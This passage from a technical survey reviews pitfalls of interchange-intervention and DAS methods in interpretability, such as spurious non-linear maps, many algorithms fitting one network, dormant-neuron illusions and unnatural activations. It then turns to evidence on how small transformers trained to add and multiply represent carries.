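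The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that gradient descent would find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps built from reversible networks, in which every step can be inverted. They started with the equality task from the original DAS experiments, where the maps reached an IIA of over 80% in small networks with random weights.

The next experiment used indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then begins a sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The assumed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. In untrained Pythia language models, the maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the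 task even when trained. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

Every kind of learned map stayed at about 50% when the assumed algorithm simply copied the first object of the equality task into a variable. The network still seemed to contain the object, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

The obvious defence is to allow only linear maps, and good evidence supports it. In the largest Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers had almost perfect IIA throughout training. A linear map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which began to improve at around step 3,000, so the linear map seems to follow what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear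 maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

However, a linear search can't find a variable that the network stores non-linearly. In the third layer of the trained equality network, linear maps do badly and non-linear maps are nearly perfect. Either the network still stores the two equalities there in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the non-linear map has reconstructed them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and it also applies to the non-linear entries that Arad and colleagues judged.

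Testing on new inputs helps more when they differ more from the training inputs. On the language task, the non-linear maps failed when the test texts contained names that didn't occur in training. A map that located the variable for the order of the names should have worked with any names. But on the equality task, the map for a random network did well on new test inputs because they came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

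### Several algorithms that fit one network

Limiting the search to plain neurons removes the problem of flexible maps, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to try every possible match. Their main example is a network that computes the XOR of two bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One algorithm computes $a \text{ OR } b$ and $a \text{ AND } b$, then checks that the first is 1 and the second is 0. Another checks separately for the inputs 10 and 01. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms that the network was deep enough to run, and tested two of them by hand. Both fitted perfectly, with an IIA of 1 for every variable. Across the two algorithms, 159 different locations in the network gave a perfect match, even without counting those that only restricted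 the range of activations in another match.

They also tried the reverse order, starting with parts of the network. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR on their own, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as logic gates. There are so many because a neuron's gate depends on which values the researcher counts as a 1. For example, a neuron that computes $a + b$ is 0 for the input 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. It's an OR gate if every value above 0.5 counts as a 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Each choice leaves further choices for the neurons in the next layer.

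XOR is an extreme case. Apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, it has only four inputs and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source, so a match doesn't rule out much. But the ambiguity got worse as the networks grew, with the median number of perfect matches rising from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

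By contrast, the number of matches fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. This suggests the ambiguity depends on how much spare capacity a network has for its task. A network that computes MD5 has to get 128 output bits right on a huge number of inputs, so far fewer algorithms should fit it, although nobody can check this by listing them all.

Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions. Finding the same carry in two places is also fairly harmless, since a network can keep copies.

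But the pragmatic view doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a network computes a carry at all. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either, because in these experiments that criterion never left just one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. A researcher can also make the test harder by looking for pairs of inputs on which two algorithms predict different outputs after a swap. Most studies test only one or two algorithms, so an algorithm with a perfect score has usually been compared with few, if any, alternatives.

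### Swaps that open a dormant route

A linear search can also succeed by combining two neurons that have nothing to do with the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

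Only $h_3$ passes the number on to the output. The neuron $h_1$ follows the input perfectly, but it is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The neuron $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

Swapping $h_1$ alone does nothing, and neither does swapping $h_2$ alone. But suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and the researcher swaps along the direction halfway between them, $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The source is larger than the base by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the swap adds 2 to both neurons:

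| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as if the direction held the number. The disconnected neuron supplies the information about the input, and the swap passes it to the dormant neuron, which changes the output. DAS selects directions by whether swapping along them produces the right output, so it could easily select this one.

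Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, which can name the indirect object of a sentence. Earlier research had found that attention heads carry the position of the names and that the feedforward layer in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. That feedforward layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the output.

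They used DAS to find one direction in the feedforward layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured each swap by the percentage drop in the model's log-odds preference for the correct name over the other. At a 100% drop the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
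|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward layer, removing the disconnected part removes most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the three name-copying attention heads don't use. All three swaps there have about the same effect, as they should if the direction carries the position.

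The test texts used different names, objects and sentence patterns from the training texts, so testing on unfamiliar inputs doesn't expose this problem. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, even though such a layer can't have learned to store the position.

The effect is also relevant to fact editing, which changes the weights of one layer so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Earlier work showed that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated these edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the changes almost stopped working.

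Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object to the word "illusion" and argue that the test for it also rejects good directions. They apply the test to the small network's $h_3$, which is the correct direction by design. The part of this direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along that part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so $h_3$ keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

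However, this calculation uses the shortened direction, which has a length of 0.45, while an ordinary swap uses directions of length 1. At that length the hidden neurons become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, so the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$ and the right direction keeps its full effect. Rescaling therefore makes $h_3$ look better in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make $h_3$ look even worse. The misleading direction also passes once it is rescaled, because with a single output both shortened directions point the same way, so this small network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the difference between the network's good and bad directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

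Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on real models. The swap in the feedforward layer made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, and they would take such a low IIA as a sign that DAS found nothing. They also point out that a preference can fall by half without changing any answers, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that moves the preference halfway still matters.

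In another experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues did change the model's answers, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair. So neither experiment shows a misleading direction with a high IIA on new inputs. Although both groups think the feedforward layer doesn't hold the position, they disagree about whether DAS suggested that it does.

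Repeating the swap without the disconnected part is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work. The residual stream is also a safer place to search than the inside of a feedforward layer. Everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through the residual stream, so a signal can't bypass the site the researcher is testing.

### Swaps that create unnatural activations

In normal use the dormant neuron is 0 for every input, but it becomes 2 after the swap. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. An interchange intervention copies values that occur on one input into the network's run on another, and the resulting combination may never occur in normal use.

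They prove geometrically that swapping one neuron's activation can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first neuron's value at $(r, 0)$ with the second's at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so lies outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For example, if a network stores decimal digits on a circle of radius 1, the digit 0 is at $(1, 0)$ and the digit 2 at $(0.31, 0.95)$. Copying only the first neuron's value from 0 into 2 gives $(1, 0.95)$, which is 1.38 from the centre and doesn't represent any digit.

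In the adder, some swaps produce unnatural combinations even if the researcher has found the right site. For example, the base 1 + 0 has a last sum bit $d_0$ of 1, and the source 1 + 1 has a carry $c_0$ of 1. If one layer holds both variables, swapping in the source's carry leaves that layer with a sum bit of 1 and a carry of 1 at position 0, which no two bits can produce. The test is partly meant to create such combinations, because they show whether the network treats the carry as a separate variable.

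Grant and colleagues measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three common methods, including Boundless DAS. For each method, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They don't conclude that earlier results are wrong, because many of these differences are harmless. Later weights may cancel the difference, or later layers may use only the sign of a value and not its exact size.

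Their example of a harmful case has three ReLU neurons whose sum decides between two classes. A positive sum means class A. The researcher calculates the average difference between the activations of the two classes in the previous layer and adds it to inputs from class B:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
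| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both changed inputs as A, so the intervention looks like a complete success. But in the first case it works only through neuron 3, which is 0 for all natural inputs, so the network never classifies a natural input as A this way.

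The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is below 0.75, the changed input still counts as class A, so a researcher who tested only low values would miss the problem. Between 0.75 and 1, the changed input becomes class C, although natural inputs don't at those values.

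Their remedy is to train the search to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect natural inputs whose variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average their activations to get a target $h^*$. They then add a penalty to the usual DAS loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h^*)\right).$$

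The first term in the brackets penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. The weight $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

The impossible combination in the adder has no natural inputs to average. A second version of the penalty avoids this problem by treating each variable's subspace separately, so it needs only examples with the right carry. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes, using the penalty alone without the DAS loss. The distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that weren't used in the search. Across their runs, the distance during training accounted for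 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

So far, this second version has worked only in very simple settings. Neither version distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones, and an unused neuron can become active even when the distance is small. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the activations and repeat the interventions in different contexts. With ReLU neurons, researchers can also easily check directly whether a swap activates any neuron that stays inactive on natural inputs.

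### Testing the search where the answer is known

A surprising result on an ordinary trained network may be a discovery or a mistake, so researchers also test their search methods on networks where they already know the variables' locations.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are an "x" by marking each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averaging the marks. Tracr gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a search for the marks has one correct answer. This makes Tracr's networks a rather easy test for a search method, since trained networks seldom separate variables so cleanly. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of their networks so that variables had to share dimensions,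 which is closer to what researchers expect in real models.

InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains transformers that learned their weights by gradient descent but have a known structure. Each network is trained to give correct outputs, to respond to swaps at assigned sites as the algorithm would, and to keep its output unchanged under swaps anywhere else. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary networks. However, this training uses the same kind of swap as DAS, so the benchmark probably favours methods that search by swapping.

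A method that is good at reproducing a model's behaviour isn't necessarily the best at finding the right parts. Arad and colleagues include InterpBench in their comparison of methods for finding a network's important connections. Random choice scores 0.44 at recovering the known connections, and the standard methods score between 0.71 and 0.81. One of the simpler methods scores 0.78 and a more elaborate one 0.71. Yet on GPT-2, the elaborate method finds connections that reproduce the model's behaviour much more closely, with an error of 0.03 compared with 0.29.

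Untrained networks are useful baselines because they haven't learned any algorithm for the search to find. The 100% IIA in untrained Pythia models therefore came from the non-linear maps. Randomising one layer and keeping the rest of the trained model, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a more precise test of whether that layer stores a variable. Neither baseline helps with the XOR networks, because several algorithms may fit a trained network perfectly even if none of them fits an untrained one.

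In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor rather than a neural network. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They could record all 3,510 of its transistors without noise while it ran three video games, which is far more than neuroscientists can do with a brain.

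"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three games still started. Almost half the transistors were necessary for all three games, and a similar number for none of them. Removing some of the others stopped only *Donkey Kong*, but those transistors were not specialised for that game. Transistors in this chip form general-purpose parts such as adders, and one game may depend on a part that the others don't need at that moment. The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

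Jonas and Kording deliberately analysed the chip without using knowledge of its design. Someone who started with the design could probably find the transistors that match the chip's registers quickly, by logging the registers' contents and searching for matches. The study is therefore a stronger warning about starting from the parts than about starting from an algorithm. It still shows that a part can be necessary for a behaviour, or closely correlated with it, without having the function that the necessity or correlation suggests.

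### Checks for a claimed match

- **New kinds of input.** The swap should work with names, numbers or formats that didn't occur while the researcher was fitting the alignment map.
- **Random weights.** The same search should fail on an untrained copy of the network, and on the trained network with random weights in the layer that supposedly holds the variable.
- **Rival algorithms.** The researcher should run the same search for other plausible algorithms and include pairs of inputs on which their predictions differ.
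- **Disconnected parts.** The effect should survive when the researcher removes everything that later layers ignore.
- **Natural activations.** The researcher should report how far the swap moves the activations from their usual range, and whether it activates neurons that are normally silent.
- **A known answer.** The method should find the right site in a compiled or specially trained network of similar size.

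## Carries in networks trained to add

Every schoolbook method for adding long numbers needs a carry. Unlike the recurrent adder in the PLOT experiments, networks that read both numbers before answering don't have to store the carry, and small networks trained to add have handled it in very different ways.

### An adder that works with totals

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network that adds two 8-bit numbers and drops any carry out of the last position. Its author expected the neurons to act as the logic gates of a binary adder, and thought the network might need at least eight layers to pass a carry from the first position to the last. Three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons were enough, with 422 parameters in total. The input bits are encoded as −1 and 1, and the first layer uses an unusual activation function shaped like one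 period of a flattened sine wave.

The author made the weights readable by repeatedly rounding those close to simple values, such as 0.25, and training further. In the first layer, the weights roughly double from each bit to the next, and matching bits of the two numbers usually have the same weight. A digital-to-analogue converter, the circuit that turns stored bits into a voltage for a loudspeaker, works the same way. The neurons add the two numbers as quantities before applying the activation function.

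The weights of one neuron show how this replaces a carry. Rounded to sixteenths, they are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 for bits 0 to 3 of both numbers. For bit 4, which is worth 16, the weight is −1 in the first number and 1 in the second. Higher bits have no weight, and the bias is −1/16. Let $t$ be the total of the lowest four bits of both numbers, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the two inputs for bit 4, each −1 or 1. The weighted sum is then

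$$z = \frac{2t-31}{16} + (\beta - \alpha).$$

The fraction is negative up to $t = 15$ and positive from $t = 16$, which is exactly when column addition carries into position 4. The second part is 0 if the two bits at position 4 are equal, and 2 or −2 if they differ. Suppose the activation function is a true sine, $\sin(\pi z/2)$. A shift of 2 in either direction reverses its sign, so the neuron's output is positive exactly when the sum bit $d_4$ is 1:

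| Sum | $t$ | Carry into position 4 | $z$ | $\sin(\pi z/2)$ | Sum bit $d_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −0.94 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 9 + 15 = 24 | 24 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 + 21 = 24 | 8 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 + 31 = 40 | 24 | 1 | 3.06 | −1.00 | 0 |

The two sums that make 24 give the neuron the same input, although only 9 + 15 has a carry into position 4. Over all inputs, the neuron's correlation with that carry is exactly zero, because the bits at position 4 reverse its output half the time. The network gets the right digit without separating the carry from the rest of the total. When the author retrained the network with a sine in the first layer, it worked in much the same way, with weights that were fractions of π.

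A search for neurons that equal a carry would therefore find none, but a search for neurons that correlate with a carry could be misleading. Another first-layer neuron depends almost entirely on the total of the three lowest bits. With a sine, its output would have a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the carry into position 3, because large totals produce carries. But the output would be about 0.9 for a total of 0, which produces no carry, and about −0.6 for a total of 14, which produces one.

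The later layers mostly combine these waves and sharpen them towards −1 and 1. For some digits, they add waves with different periods to make a wave that no first-layer neuron produces.

### Neurons that add the carried one

A transformer trained on decimal digits can come much closer to the schoolbook method. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The networks take in both numbers at once and output all three digits of the answer together. Six networks with different starting weights all reached perfect accuracy.

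In the first layer, attention combines the two digits in each column. The activations then fall into groups by whether the column sums to at least 10. Sums of 9 have their own group because a carry from the right turns them into 10. In the second layer, an attention head that Kruthoff calls the decision head brings in information from the column to the right, and the final feedforward layer then adds the carried 1.

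To test this division of work, Kruthoff set the output of each part to zero and checked whether wrong digits were off by exactly one:

| Digit checked | Without the decision head | Without the final feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds, no carries in the sum | 52% right, 48% one too high | 90% right, 10% one too high |
| Tens, no carries in the sum | 31% right, 69% one too high | 95% right, 5% one too high |
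| Hundreds, carry from the tens | 100% right | 14% right, 86% one too low |
| Tens, carry from the ones | 100% right | 10% right, 90% one too low |

Without the decision head, the networks still add every carried 1 they should, but they also add many they shouldn't. The head seems to prevent the networks from adding a 1 to columns that don't need it. Without the feedforward layer, the networks can still add the digits in each column but usually leave out the carry.

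Kruthoff then looked for the responsible neurons among the 128 in that layer, counting a neuron as a carry neuron if its activation was higher on any of four groups of sums with carries than on sums without any. In one network, about 86 neurons met this criterion. Setting them to zero left every sum without a carry correct and removed every carry from the others, so 253 + 164 would come out as 317 instead of 417.

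This is a clean result, but 86 neurons are two thirds of the layer, and removing the whole layer had nearly the same effect. A larger network, with 1,024 neurons in the layer, gives better evidence that the rule selects the right neurons. Removing the whole layer usually damaged every kind of sum, while removing only the 650 or so that the rule chose affected just the carrying. The rule was less successful in some networks trained on less data. Removing about 64 neurons from these networks still left 57% of the carried digits correct, so something else must also have been adding the carried one.

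Kruthoff's neurons also hold the carry in a weaker sense than the sites in an interchange intervention. Setting them to zero shows that the network needs them to add the carried one, but not that activating them in a sum without a carry would make the answer one too high.

### Predicting errors from a missing carry

Some trained adders compute carries but can't pass them across enough columns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. This order makes the task harder because a carry from the ones column can change the leading digit, which the network has to write first.

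"Understanding Addition in Transformers" divides addition into three calculations on a single column: adding its digits modulo 10, checking whether they add up to at least 10, and checking whether they add up to exactly 9. For a middle digit of the answer, one of the network's three attention heads reads the digit's own column, and the other two read the next two columns to the right. The network can therefore account for a carry from the next column, and for one from the column after that if the digits in between add up to 9. It can't account for carries that start further to the right.

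Take 55555 + 44445. The ones column makes 10, and every other column makes 9, so the carry should travel through the whole number:

| Position | Column total | True carry in | Carry in from two columns | Correct digit | Predicted digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

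The procedure gives 099000 instead of 100000. Quirke and Barez tested sums of this kind and found that the network does badly on them, although it handles 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through only one column whose digits sum to 9. Long cascades are so rare that they barely affect the network's average error. Quirke and Barez found the problem because the algorithm, as they described it, had no way to pass the carry on.

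Removing the head that adds the digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. But some details of the account are less certain. Quirke and Barez didn't test how the feedforward layer combines the three results, and the network seems to use a better method for the leading digits, which they couldn't work out. In a later paper, they report that the network answers 555 + 446 with 0901. That answer is consistent with a network that looks only one column to the right, whereas the original procedure would give 0001.

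Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in their three-digit adder, which has two layers and gets 98.01% of new sums right. Just before it writes the first digit of the answer, three attention heads in the first layer bring in the hundreds digits, and the fourth brings in the tens digits. No head reliably brings in the ones digits. The hundreds and tens digits are enough unless the tens digits add up to 9. In 253 + 342 = 595 and 256 + 347 = 603, for example, the hundreds and tens columns have the same totals, so whether the answer begins with 5 or 6 depends on the ones digits.

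The network made mistakes only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. It answered 80.06% of these correctly, so it must get some information about the ones digits, and Huang and colleagues occasionally saw a vague trace of them in the second layer. A tenth of all pairs of tens digits add up to 9, so the 19.94% error rate on these sums accounts for the network's overall error rate of 1.99%.

Finding that the ones digits have a missing route is a stronger result than a list of hard examples would be. A researcher who only looked at the wrong answers might notice that the tens digits always add up to 9, but wouldn't know which part of the network caused the mistakes. The missing route explains them, and an engineer who knew about it would know what to repair.

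### A cascade with three values

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tried to train networks that don't fail on long cascades. They trained 46 models, mostly with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and 29 of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The accurate networks also output the answer from left to right, so they must compute whether a carry will reach the leading digit before they output anything.

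A carry with only two values isn't enough for a column that adds up to 9, because it carries only if it receives a carry. Quirke and colleagues therefore give each column $i$ one of three values:

$$T_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the digits make 8 or less} \\ 1 & \text{if they make 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if they make 9.} \end{cases}$$

$U$ means that the carry is still uncertain. In the ones column, a 9 counts as 0 because no carry can arrive from the right. To combine a column $X$ with the column $Y$ to its right, the algorithm uses

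$$\text{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For 55555 + 44445, the values from left to right are $U, U, U, U, 1$. Each $U$ takes its value from the column to its right, so every $U$ becomes 1, and the network can determine that the answer begins with 1. For 55555 + 44444, the last value is 0, so the answer, 099999, begins with 0.

Quirke and colleagues trained accurate networks first, then studied their attention and activations and wrote this algorithm to explain the patterns they found. They tested it on the networks and discarded earlier versions that failed. They analyzed "nodes", which are larger than neurons. Each node is an attention head or a whole feedforward layer at one position in the text.

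An automated search looked in each network for nodes that read the right digits, separate the three values of $T_i$ and come in an order that the algorithm allows. It found the full set in all 27 accurate networks that do addition, including those that also subtract. The positions of the nodes and the number of spare copies varied between networks. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random nodes instead. When they replaced the outputs with activations from other sums, which is a harsher test, the network with the chosen nodes retained 62%.

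The search alone doesn't show that a carry passes through a run of nines, so they examined four networks more closely. They swapped activations between sums that differ in the carry that decides a digit, and only that digit changed. Swaps between sums with the same carry had no such effect. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the answer jumped at a threshold, as it should if the network treats the carry as either 0 or 1.

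These tests also showed that removing parts one at a time can miss parts that matter. No single node was necessary for the carry, because others could compensate. In a network that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers, three heads deliver the borrow, which is subtraction's version of the carry. Swapping all three changed the digit every time, but swapping any one of them had almost no effect, which is why the original map left some of them out.

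There is good evidence that these networks use a resolved carry, at least in the four that Quirke and colleagues studied closely. They couldn't show that any particular head selects the column that decides the carry, and in networks that add longer numbers, their probes didn't clearly show where the carry comes from.

### Depth, training data and digit order

The accurate adders differ from the inaccurate ones because of both their training data and their size. Quirke and colleagues changed 60% of the training sums so that more columns would add up to 9, because the longest cascades occur in only about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit sums. But neither more cascades nor more attention heads lowered the loss of the one-layer network. The smallest network that clearly improved had two layers with three heads each.

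The performance of Kruthoff's networks also depends on their training data. Networks trained only on three-digit sums got 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. When Kruthoff added 100 six-digit examples to the training data, the networks became almost perfect on six-digit sums and developed the same carrying mechanism for them. The mechanism for short numbers doesn't automatically extend to new positions, even though a person would use the same rule there.

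A network that writes the ones digit first can avoid a long carry cascade, because it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. If a column has digits $x$ and $y$, and $w$ is the digit written below them, the column carries exactly when $w < x + y$. For 5 + 4, for example, a 9 in the answer means that no carry arrived and none leaves, while a 0 means that one arrived and another leaves. These three digits are enough to determine the carry into the next column, however many columns in a row sum to 9.

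Zarechnev and Anthropic's language model Claude (2026) used this order in *MicroAdder* to train a one-layer, 57-parameter transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. The transformer answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. Its feedforward layer has two hidden neurons, which they describe as carry detectors. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains how such neurons could work in a slightly larger version. That version places the ten digits on an arc, and attention averages the points for a column's two digits, $x$ and $y$. The height of the average point increases with $x + y$, so the feedforward layer can check whether the total reaches 10.

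The evidence for these two neurons is weaker than for the larger adders. With only one hidden neuron, accuracy on individual digits fell to 60%, which suggests the network needs both but doesn't show what either holds. *MicroAdder* is also inconsistent about the carry. It first says that the network can't use its earlier answer digits and must compute the carry from the input, but later says that the smallest version passes carries through its answers. With only two neurons, it would be easy to test what each one holds by swapping their activations between sums.

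Training data mattered here too. When 30% of the training sums were carry-heavy, only about one in ten runs of an earlier version learned to add. All three runs of a nearly identical network learned when the share was raised to 80% and the return to ordinary sums was smoother. The smallest hand-built adder on the leaderboard that Papailiopoulos maintains for such networks has 10 parameters, so a solution can be much simpler than any that training has found so far.

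A network may also get a carry right before it has learned to compute one. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a transformer learns to add numbers of up to four digits, writing the ones digit first. The first digit it learns to predict is the leading one, which is the final carry. This carry can depend on every lower digit, but for about 90% of random sums the leading digits of the two numbers determine it. A probe for the carry at this stage could therefore score well even if the network does not pass carries from one digit to the next.

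The training method also affects how easily researchers can follow the carry. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. In the ordinary one, attention spreads over many positions. The other was trained with a penalty on unnecessary attention. Its first layer attends to the digits of the column, and its second attends to the carry only when the sum needs one.

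### Larger carries in multiplication

In long multiplication, each column adds up several products, so the carry can be much larger than 1. Write $S_c$ for the total of the products in column $c$ and $\gamma_c$ for the carry into it. The answer digit and the next carry are

$$d_c = (S_c + \gamma_c) \bmod 10, \qquad \gamma_{c+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{S_c + \gamma_c}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

If the products add up to 47 and the carry is 10, the total is 57, so the digit is 7 and the next carry is 5.

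Transformers often fail to learn multiplication when they have to answer without written working. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gave a network the extra training goal of letting a linear probe read the running sum from its activations, and the network learned to multiply. The researchers trained the network to hold an intermediate variable, whereas the rest of this work looks for such variables in networks that are already trained.

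In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, and improved accuracy by changing only the format. With the digits written next to each other, the network got 1% of the answers right. With a space between the digits, three runs got 78%, 80% and 89%. A transformer predicts each digit from the position before it, and in the compact format that position also has to represent the previous digit. Satariyan and colleagues think a space helps because its position doesn't have to represent a digit as well. However, they trained the compact version only once, and the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in.

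The networks learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, because the middle columns combine the most products and receive the largest carries. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a related pattern when one factor has a single digit. The ones digit, which needs no carry, and the leading digit, which is only a carry, are learned fastest.

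At the space before an answer digit, the activations in the middle layers form a ring, and the position on the ring follows the carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. No single neuron needs to track the carry. To test whether the network uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues swapped the activations at that space between multiplications with the same or nearly the same column total but different carries. With a column total of 47, for example, replacing a carry of 10 with one of 5 should change the digit from 7 to 2. For column 3, counting from 0 at the right, swaps after the third layer changed the digit as predicted in 46% of cases, swaps after the fourth in 67% and swaps after the fifth in 84%. A swap after the last layer would not show whether the network uses the ring, because the activations there already determine the answer.

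Matching the column totals was essential. When the researchers instead put in the average activations of all multiplications with the desired carry, the success rate in one test was 10%, compared with 85 to 95% for matched pairs. The average mixes many column totals, so it disturbs the column total, which the digit also depends on.

In some of the middle columns, the carry takes a less direct route. For column 4, the swap at the column's own space has no effect until late in the network. Before that, the carry is at the space for the next higher digit, which the network writes first and which also depends on the carry. A search limited to column 4's own space would have missed the carry at this earlier stage.

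Most of the remaining mistakes are in the middle digits and are off by exactly one. An error of one in the carry would explain this, but so would a small error in the answer digit itself, since the network also places digits in order on a circle. The swaps also can't distinguish a site that holds only the carry from one that holds the finished total $S_c + \gamma_c$, because the two multiplications have the same $S_c$. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs whose column totals have different last digits could distinguish them.

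## Modular arithmetic and other periodic codes

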